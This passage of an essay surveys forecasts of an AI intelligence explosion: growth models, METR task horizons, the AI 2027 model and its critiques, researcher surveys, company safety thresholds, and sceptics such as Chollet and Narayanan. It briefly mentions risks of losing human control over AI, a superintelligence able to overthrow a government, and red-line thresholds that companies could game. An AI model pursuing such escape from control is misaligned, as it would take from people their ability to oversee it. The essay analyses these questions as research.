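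Chan and colleagues accept that even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because engineers would still have to run experiments, find supplies of unusual materials and satisfy regulators. They note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. A more capable designer could not shorten a trial that follows patients for five years. Better simulations or more robots could shorten some of these waits, but nobody has listed which ones, or by how much.

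## If that route is right, how well does it fix the date?

Suppose the loop works, r is above 1, and an AI company hands all its research to AI systems. If r is 1.39 and software is doubling every 4.5 months at the handover, the smooth formula reaches infinity 16.65 months later. Li and colleagues, who offer all their dates as illustrations, asked how precise such a figure can be.

Even the smooth formula gives three dates, spread over more than seven months, because "doubling every 4.5 months" has at least three meanings. In the calculation above, software starts growing at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months if the rate stayed the same. Because the rate rises, the first doubling takes 3.94 months. If the phrase instead means that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the formula reaches infinity after 19 months. If it means a growth rate of 1/4.5, or 22%, a month, the formula reaches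 infinity after 11.5 months.

### When progress comes in lumps

The formula treats progress as smooth, but researchers make separate discoveries at irregular intervals. Li and colleagues built a version in which each new idea arrives after a random wait and multiplies software quality by a fixed factor. The average wait shortens as the software improves. As in radioactive decay, a long wait so far doesn't make the next event any more likely. They changed only the size of the ideas and kept the starting pace the same.

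| Each idea multiplies quality by | Average time to infinity (months) | 5% to 95% range (months) | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost none |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

If each idea improves the software by 1%, doubling it takes about seventy ideas, so long and short waits mostly cancel out. If each idea makes it ten times better, the wait for the first one alone averages fifteen months, and no later idea can make up for a long wait. Nobody knows which row is closest to AI research, since there is no agreed way to count ideas or measure their size. Real ideas also vary in size, which makes the date harder to predict. Li and colleagues proved that, for a given average wait, the date is easiest to predict when all the ideas are equally large.

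As the event approaches, the forecast gets more precise in months, but not in proportion to the time left. If each idea doubles the software, the remaining wait at any moment averages 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 5% to 95% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. So a government that needs a year to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready has to start while doublings still take at least 5.6 months. In this example they take 4.5 months on the first day, so even starting then would be too late for a 95% chance.

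### Why the average wait is infinite

These ranges assume that r is exactly 1.39, but estimates of r are much less certain. Li and colleagues used an estimate with a 90% range from 0.727 to 2.094 and spread the probability smoothly across it. This gives about a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. In the other 26% of cases, the loop never runs away, so there is no date.

When r exceeds 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, close to the original figure, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite, even though the explosion is certain to happen in all these cases.

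The wait depends on how far r is above 1. The formula gives a little over five years if r is 1.1, 54 years if r is 1.01, and 536 years if r is 1.001. Each time r gets ten times closer to 1, the wait gets ten times longer, but the chance of r being that close gets ten times smaller. Each of these steps therefore adds the same amount to the average, and since the steps never end, the average has no limit.

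A forecaster should therefore give a median and a range here. Getting an average from a model like this requires cutting off the longest waits, and the result depends mostly on where the cutoff is.

### Delays and diversions

An idea makes AI researchers better only after a company has used it to train and release a new model. Any fixed delay of this kind removes the infinity in Li and colleagues' model. If the delay is three months, for example, research done from January to March depends on the software that existed from October to December. That software was finite, so progress by the end of March is finite too, and the same is true of every three months after that.

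Even so, with a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the number of doublings so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If software had doubled ten times by one summer, it would have doubled about twenty times by the winter and forty by the next summer. Ord reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He showed that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time it takes to go once round the loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. He also described growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. If AI research follows a curve like that, the formula no longer gives a date, and the forecaster has to choose a level, as Kurzweil did.

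Companies can also change the date by deciding what their AI researchers work on. If half of them always did something other than improving AI, such as safety research, the smooth formula's 16.65 months would become about 44. If that share rose as the software improved, to 47% when software was ten times better and 85% when it was a thousand times better, growth would be exponential and would never reach infinity. A forecaster who knew every technical quantity exactly would still have to predict these choices.

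### How soon could anyone tell?

Li and colleagues also asked how soon an observer could tell an explosion from steady growth. Their observer has a much easier job than any real one. She sees every idea as it arrives, knows the starting pace, and only has to decide whether ideas keep coming at the same rate or each one speeds up the next by a known amount. She accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction.

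If each idea improves software by 1%, she needs 130 ideas, which take 6.6 months on average and leave about ten months. If each idea doubles the software, she needs nine, which take 17.3 months and leave less than two. (The match with the median wait above is a coincidence.) If each idea brings a tenfold improvement, she can't be sure until about eight days before the end. People outside the companies mostly see finished models and benchmark scores, though they may get other clues by talking to staff. So an explosion made up of a few big breakthroughs is the hardest kind to date in advance and to recognise in time.

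### When would the clock start?

All of these waits begin on the day AI takes over the whole of AI research, and forecasters have to date that day separately. Most of them begin with METR's measurements of task length, known as task horizons. METR works out a model's horizon roughly like this:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes them.
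2. An AI model tries the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% in a stricter version.

A model with an 80% horizon of four hours will usually succeed at a job that takes a person four hours, though it may finish in a few minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam notes that the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

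To turn this into a date, someone has to decide how long a horizon is enough. The forecast behind *AI 2027* concerned a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's programming thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply. Eli Lifland thought such an AI would need an 80% horizon of ten years, while another forecaster thought six weeks would be enough. The table starts from a four-hour horizon in April 2026, counts 2,000 working hours in a year, and uses the two rates at which METR has seen horizons double.

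| Horizon needed | Doubling every three months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | late 2027 | late 2029 |
| Ten years | spring 2029 | mid-2033 |

Nothing in the table assumes that AI speeds up its own development, yet the dates differ by nearly six years.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

The scenario put about 40% of its probability on a curve that rises faster than this. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. As in von Foerster's arithmetic, the times have a finite sum, here 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start. The model also included a speedup of AI research by AI.

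In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym went through the model's code and published a long critique. One objection was that the date of the infinity doesn't depend on how good AI is at the start. A Reddit user had put in a starting horizon of 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The simulations also treated the 10% as certain, although the result depends heavily on it.

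The physicist also fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted the past almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. This is the most damaging criticism because eleven points are too few to show which curve is right, and better programming can't fix that.

The authors preferred a second model, which was supposed to start from a trend in RE-Bench scores. Its code used dates that the forecasters had supplied themselves instead of the fitted trend. Lifland said that the trend had informed those dates.

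Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model and its description. He still thought it was the least bad model anyone had, and argued that publishing it let other people see the reasoning and improve on it. The physicist mainly worried about people basing life decisions on it. Publishing it was a good idea, but the least bad model can still be a poor guide to a date. Lifland seems to have agreed, since he allowed for undiscovered mistakes. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later reported that the model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, while Lifland's own median was 2030.

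In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved a year later, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

### Two years of revisions

The group replaced its first model with the AI Futures Model around the start of 2026. The first milestone the new model forecasts is an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. It has 33 adjustable numbers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative with eight, and criticises the larger model for relying too much on one number, which sets whether the horizon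 grows faster than exponentially. Changing that number alone can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

The group agreed that this was a weakness. In August Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. They preferred uplift. For the simple version of that method, Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and five months for each doubling of the uplift minus one. Growing from 1 to 19 takes that quantity about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

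Uplift is easier to interpret than a horizon but harder to measure. Estimates from Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while a METR trial found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. The same calculation gives 2030 starting from 1.04, and mid-2027 starting from 4 with doublings every three and a half months. The group's three methods gave similar dates, which encouraged Kokotajlo, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admitted they might have been subconsciously steering towards what they already believed.

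AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the group's other posts make it possible to follow how Kokotajlo's median has moved.

| When | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
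| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Roughly, a company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would choose AI researchers without people over the world's best human team without AI. That is a harder milestone than the automated coder, so the median has moved earlier since January by more than the difference between the dates. Forecasters should change their minds as evidence arrives, but a date that moves two years later and then two years earlier within thirty months was never accurate to within a year.

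The last change followed METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

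They used several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. They also reran the analysis with the AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulations that showed a speed-up of 1.7, and got a median of February 2027. This second method is hard to trust. The observed speed-up was unlikely under the model, which suggests that something in the model was wrong, and their search for the fault reached no firm conclusion. The remaining simulations are also the model's most extreme ones. Several of the simple methods rely on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

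In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic said METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that people need far more concrete evidence.

### Benchmarks and real work

Naam argues that the horizons themselves are misleading. In September and November OpenAI published data on how often its AI succeeded at real research tasks of different lengths inside the company, and Google DeepMind released similar data. The AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for badly specified tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes long at Google. Horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some gap is expected, because METR times capable programmers who are new to a task, and an expert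 in the area might be ten times quicker.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so starting from the lower figure delays any threshold by about fifteen months if horizons double every three months, and by about three years if they double every seven. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. At that rate, the delay would be longer still. The growth rate is the right thing to measure, but a few months of data from one company can't settle it.

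On the other side, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that the 50% horizon is about twenty times longer on large programming jobs whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. Redwood had expected a factor of about four. It also estimates that the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work inside AI companies is a factor of only two or three. The horizon evidently varies with the kind of work, so the date depends on which kind limits the pace of AI research.

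### Where the forecasters stand

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, together for a debate in late November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says the two forecasters agreed more than he expected. They differed most on whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

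Patel's position falls between them. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes him as predicting that by 2030 AI will be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". He came to this view after a year and a half of arguing that current models are less useful than they look because they can't learn on the job as people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he defends the prediction against readers who say AI performs much worse in their own work.

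Others are closer to Kokotajlo. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed down and there was still nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, also assuming nobody slows down. Many of these people know and read one another, and most changed their forecasts after the same METR report, so their forecasts are not independent.

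Four inputs account for most of the spread in these dates:

- **The starting point.** Benchmarks put AI several doublings further along than the records of real work at OpenAI and Google.
- **The threshold.** Six weeks and ten years are both serious answers to how long a horizon an automated coder needs.
- **The shape of the curve.** An exponential and a curve that bends upwards can fit the same past and differ by decades.
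- **What happens after automation.** This depends on r, on how long each round of training takes, and on how much the last unautomated tasks hold things up.

The first input is the easiest to settle, since companies already have the records. The fourth may not be settled until it is too late to help forecasters. Most of the forecasts also leave out a fifth input, whether companies or governments will choose to slow down. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast only what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, so if governments step in, a missed date won't show that its forecast was wrong.

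One forecaster at the AI Futures Project thought another year of evidence should, on average, narrow the range of dates for the automated coder. But he added that if progress turned out slower than expected, the range might widen, because the remaining probability would spread over more of the future.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about a single event, so its outcome won't settle much. Suppose Kokotajlo gives it a 50% chance of happening before 2029 and Erdil gives it 20%. Someone who trusts them equally today should favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1 if it happens by then, and Erdil by 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't. Their predictions for 2027 may be more informative. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry about as fast as a person.

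## How do AI researchers treat the idea?

Kokotajlo and Erdil give very different odds for an intelligence explosion before 2029, but both think the question deserves an answer. AI researchers were already arguing about it in 2007, when Ben Goertzel defended Kurzweil in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*. He was responding to Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist who had argued against the idea that machines would bring about a singularity by repeatedly improving themselves. Goertzel had helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which many people now use for human-level AI.

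Goertzel thought that McDermott's arguments failed and that Kurzweil had worked out one plausible scenario, in which engineers reach human-level AI by copying the brain. He suggested another, in which AI systems quite unlike people reach that level first by acting in virtual worlds. Goertzel was right to take the subject seriously, but neither scenario fits the language models that now prove famous theorems.

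### From reassurance to warning

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. Its members included Margaret Boden, the British sceptic about long-range prediction. They talked by email and phone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

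In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. The group that studied these questions wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why experts felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman did not explain why experts felt this way, but they mentioned that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing, which may have been the main reason.

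"Low likelihood", the phrase they used, is no easier to score than Kurzweil's "will". It could mean 1% or 20%, and they gave no period. Some panellists saw part of the problem and recommended research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to separate its different forms. This was probably the panel's most useful suggestion on the subject, and the equation with the returns parameter r goes some way towards meeting it. (The panel did better on nearer dangers. It warned that criminals and hostile governments might one day use AI in malicious software, and they now do.)

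The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, had trouble with its name. When a possible supporter asked an AI researcher whether the Institute was serious, the researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, apparently having read no further than the word "singularity", but the Institute's summary of its work did not mention accelerating change.

In December 2012 Singularity University took over the Singularity Summit, and the Institute agreed to change its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. In its announcement, MIRI (2013) added that it was moving towards technical research and that researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. Although it dropped the word "singularity", its mission was still to make sure that smarter-than-human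 intelligence benefits society. Fisher and Severini describe others who distanced themselves from the movement's language because Kurzweil's account sounded mystical, but doubt that they gave up the movement's assumptions.

In September 2026 Horvitz co-wrote the warning by Chan and colleagues, who want heads of government to prepare urgently for an intelligence explosion. He had not necessarily contradicted himself, because AI systems did almost no AI research in 2009, and by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's. Someone who gave an explosion a 2% chance in 2009 and a 40% chance in 2026 could have been reasonable both times. But the panel's subject was the long term, and its advice that scientists reassure people about it was bad if the explosion comes.

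### What the surveys can tell us

Horvitz is one person, and people who sign warnings are not typical of their field, so researchers have surveyed larger groups. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median answer of a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

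Of the 549 people invited to take the survey, 170 replied. Of those, 72 had attended conferences on human-level AI, and people who go to such conferences tend to think it achievable. Another 43 came from a conference on the philosophy of AI. Only 26 of the 250 members of a Greek AI association replied, as did 29 of the 100 most cited AI researchers. The median respondent in the most cited group gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050, ten years later than the median respondent from the human-level AI conferences. That gap is modest, but the views of the 71 most cited researchers who didn't reply are unknown, and researchers who found the question silly were probably less likely to reply.

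Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run a better survey four times since 2016, inviting people who had recently published at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the 2024 respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

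AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 rated how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was roughly that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, progress in AI and other technology will speed up, and within five years this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. The median answer in both years was "about even", meaning 41% to 60%.

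The first edition had far fewer respondents, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the full spread of their answers. Of those respondents, 29% put the chance above 60%, 21% thought it about even, and half put it at 40% or less. These answers are far from the panel's reassurance in 2009, and they predate the first large language models.

A researcher can give the argument an even chance of being right without giving an explosion an even chance, because the argument is only that the loop "could" speed things up. The argument also starts after AI has taken over nearly all research, and the question doesn't cover when that will happen. Grace and colleagues asked separately what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 20% chance of dramatically faster technological progress within two years and 80% within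 thirty. For AI vastly better than people at all professions, the figures were 10% and 60%. So the typical respondent thought that superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI within thirty years, but not within two.

The dates are less reliable, because they depend heavily on how the question is asked. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all *tasks* better than people by 2047, and all *occupations* by 2116. These are nearly the same event, but the answers are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by particular years. For the same event, the first group's estimate was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The date combining both groups' answers moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year in the previous six.

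Grace and colleagues point out that these researchers are experts on AI, not on forecasting. In 2023 the researchers gave AI less than an even chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem within ten years, and it solved one in less than three.

AAAI also returned to the subject in a March 2025 study. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, 76% of the 475 AI researchers in the study thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Like McCarthy, most of them thought something was missing. But a person who holds that view can still expect an intelligence explosion if they think AI systems will be good at finding what is missing.

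### Twenty-five interviews

Interviewers can ask people why they gave their answers, which a survey can't do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven had written relevant papers, such as critiques or defences of the intelligence explosion. Eight had been involved in conference workshops on subjects like self-improving models. The other ten came through personal contacts, some made on a training programme for AI safety researchers, or through earlier participants, whom the interviewers asked to suggest people who might disagree.

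Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share doesn't necessarily hold for AI researchers in general, because the interviewers looked for people who had already thought about the subject, and six out of seven of those invited didn't take part. One participant, a PhD student, doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

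Many of the worried interviewees also had doubts, since a person can take a risk seriously without thinking it likely. In sixteen interviews, people were sceptical of explosive growth on technical grounds, and in eleven they mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

Academics doubted the explosion more than company researchers did, and more often thought that automating research would require a conceptual breakthrough. The participants offered several explanations. Company researchers had seen earlier objections turn out to be false, and they regularly discussed self-improving AI with their leaders' encouragement. Academics had seen decades of broken promises and worked in a culture that rewards criticism. One said that raising such ideas in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".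 Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, and the companies have investors to impress.

All of these could be true at once, so we can learn little from the split about who is right. The split also has exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher thought the change would be gradual and was already under way.

Participants used "singularity", "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" in much the same way, so the distinctions between Yudkowsky's three schools had largely disappeared in conversation. Two people disliked "intelligence explosion". Participant 1, a research scientist at a leading AI company, defended the older word, saying "though it is mocked, the term singularity is good". This participant saw the singularity as an event horizon because they could not picture what would follow a system that rapidly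 improved itself.

Participant 1 also had a schedule for getting there. They assumed that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months and that it needed perhaps five more doublings to reach 40 hours, a working week, which would take 20 months, until spring 2027. Participant 1 took the event-horizon view of what comes after self-improving AI but treated the approach to it as an engineering project, which is roughly Vinge's 1993 position with better data.

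### Smaller events

When Field and colleagues asked interview participants what would change their minds, most named something that others could check. A professor suggested a model that writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. A researcher at a nonprofit suggested an AI system that trains a modest language model with almost no help. Neither of these would itself be a singularity.

Researchers have been breaking the singularity into smaller steps in this way for some years. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI by the share of skilled adults it outperforms. "Competent" AI beats at least half of them, "expert" AI 90%, "virtuoso" AI 99% and "superhuman" AI all of them. They graded narrow and general ability separately, since a chess program can be superhuman at chess and unable to do anything else. On a scale like this, human-level AI arrives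 in stages, and people who disagree about whether it has arrived can check which grade each of them means.

Researchers can also turn the explosion into a measurable question. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about AI progress becoming more than three times as fast. METR later estimated a speedup of about two times for Anthropic. That estimate used a different baseline, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but both describe how much faster AI progress becomes.

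Scoring such questions requires figures from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to make companies report how much of their AI research is automated, how fast their AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions about research. They also want auditors working inside the companies. Regular figures on progress and research effort would let outsiders estimate r instead of arguing over publication counts.

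Forecasters of smaller events can find out they are wrong much sooner than Kurzweil, who predicted a singularity in 2045. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. It asked for the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, which Naam puts at about four hours. In another of the Institute's surveys, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on the hard problems of a programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of those problems soon after the survey closed.

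### Thresholds, and one that a company has crossed

AI companies have written some of these smaller events into their safety policies. The policies set thresholds, each of which pairs an ability that a model might gain with the precautions the company must have in place when it does. OpenAI's April 2025 policy treats AI that can improve itself as a "critical" risk and gives two ways to recognise it. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. The lagging indicator is close to a definition of an intelligence explosion that people could check by timing new generations of models.

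Precise thresholds are easier to check than vague ones, but also easier to game. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a company could appear to have crossed the lagging threshold by releasing small upgrades more often, or appear not to have crossed it by holding back a generation.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, which is met if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, in an amended version of the regulatory filing it made before selling shares to the public. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

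Whether a policy relies on observed or expected progress can change when a company has to act. Suppose a company's threshold is a doubling of its pace of progress, its current models make it 1.6 times as fast, and its staff expect next year's models to make it 2.5 times as fast. The company has already met the threshold if expectation is enough, but if the policy requires observation, it doesn't have to act until someone measures a doubling.

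The second rule is better for safety. Precautions take months to put in place, and Li and colleagues found that even an ideal observer might recognise an explosion only days before the end. Warnings should therefore come before anyone can be sure that an explosion is under way.

As a forecast, though, the declaration is incomplete, because Anthropic didn't attach a date or a probability to the event. If no speed-up of that size appears in 2027, the company can say that it meant 2028, or that it was being careful, and both may be true. The timing is also curious, because five days earlier METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Perhaps Anthropic had less confidence in that estimate than in its own expectations, or didn't count the doubling as an effect of its current models alone.

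### Novelists, futurists and researchers

A novelist, a futurist and a researcher can all write "the singularity" and be doing quite different things.

| | Starting point | Evidence used | What counts as being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | A premise | None needed, though real science helps | The story doesn't hold together |
| Futurist | A long trend | Prices, past inventions, historical milestones | The date passes and nothing happens |
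| Researcher | Something AI can do now | Benchmarks, experiments, company records | A measurement misses the prediction |

The table describes the work better than the people, some of whom fit more than one description. Vinge wrote novels and also gave dates for the singularity. Kurzweil, the best-known futurist, has worked at Google. *AI 2027* is a story with two endings, but its lead author used to work at OpenAI, and it includes enough numerical predictions that the team has graded it twice. Researchers who extend METR's doublings to 2028 use Kurzweil's method over a much shorter period. They could also make the same mistake he did, because they have to decide which level matters.

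Fisher and Severini recount that Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the September warning, once attributed the disagreement between AI optimists and pessimists to mood, and his own worries partly to being "mildly depressed".

Scientific judgment is hardest to separate from commercial interest at the AI companies, because they employ many of the best-informed researchers and also need the forecast to be exciting. Kristian Kersting, a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Fortune (2025) that businesses had made big investments which "have to pay off". He thought their warnings could serve the same purpose, since a company that calls its product too dangerous for anyone else to operate makes everybody depend on it. A startup founder told Field and colleagues in an interview that the leading laboratories have to raise perhaps another $20 billion every year, and must manage investors'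 expectations to do so.

When Anthropic tells possible shareholders in a filing that it expects AI to speed up its own development, it is both warning them of a danger and telling them that its product is improving fast. Companies can be liable for false statements in such filings, which makes the claim more trustworthy than a remark on a podcast. But even an honest company would tend to hire people who believe in rapid progress, and would hear mostly from them.

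Academics have interests too. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that academics feared losing funding if they talked about such things. The commercial motive is larger, but it can't explain why people with no shares to sell, such as Hinton, give similar warnings. Still, the commercial motive is a good reason to prefer published measurements to company announcements.

### Researchers who reject the idea

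François Chollet, a French AI researcher then at Google, made the best-known case against an intelligence explosion in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He had two main arguments.

Chollet's first argument is that intelligence is always adapted to a situation. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. People solve problems with language, books, tools and other people, so most of what we call human intelligence lies outside any single brain. A cleverer brain in the same surroundings would therefore not achieve proportionately more. Chollet pointed out that many people with exceptionally high IQs do nothing remarkable, and that no individual has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own.

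The second argument is about systems that already improve themselves, such as science, whose results help scientists build better instruments and do more science. The world has far more scientists than a century ago, and they have much better tools, yet Chollet judges that progress has been roughly steady rather than explosive. Discoveries get harder, researchers spend more time keeping up with one another's work, and whenever one bottleneck disappears another turns up.

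The second argument has held up better. It applies Thorstad's point about fishing to science as a whole, and the figures that give the American economy an r of about a third support it. But it leaves out that better AI software in effect produces more AI researchers, whereas scientific discoveries don't directly produce more scientists. The feedback loop in AI research could therefore be stronger than the one in science, and researchers estimate r to try to find out whether it is strong enough.

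The first argument looks weaker when the proposal is for millions of copies of a system to work in an AI laboratory, with its code, chips and records, than when it is for a lone genius. Companies are deliberately adapting AI systems to work in that setting. Chollet's point applies more strongly to the further assumption that a system brilliant at AI research will also be brilliant at running a farm or a foreign ministry.

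Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the critics of AI risk estimates, put forward a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They argued that inventing AI methods, building useful products and changing how organisations work are separate stages that each take time, and that the last takes longest. For example, factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged whole factories around many small motors.

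Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that "superintelligence" is a useful concept, because people may already be close to the best possible performance in some tasks. They therefore predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is more useful than most claims on either side because forecasting tournaments can test it.

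Their account fits the economy of 2026 fairly well, since AI has made remarkable discoveries without yet causing mass unemployment or a jump in growth. It fits AI research less well. Most of the delays they describe arise when a hospital or a bank has to trust a new tool, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators. An AI company that uses a new model in its own research avoids most of these delays, since its staff helped to build the model. If an intelligence explosion happens, it will start in AI research, where these delays are shortest. They could reasonably reply that experiments and chips would still hold it back, but that is an argument about the value of r, not about how normal technologies spread.

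In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay, because many readers had taken "normal" to mean unimportant. Later that year they wrote an article with members of the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that today's systems are still a normal technology. They also agreed that if someone soon developed and deployed AI able to do practically everything people can do, it would not be a normal technology. They still disagree about whether that will happen soon.
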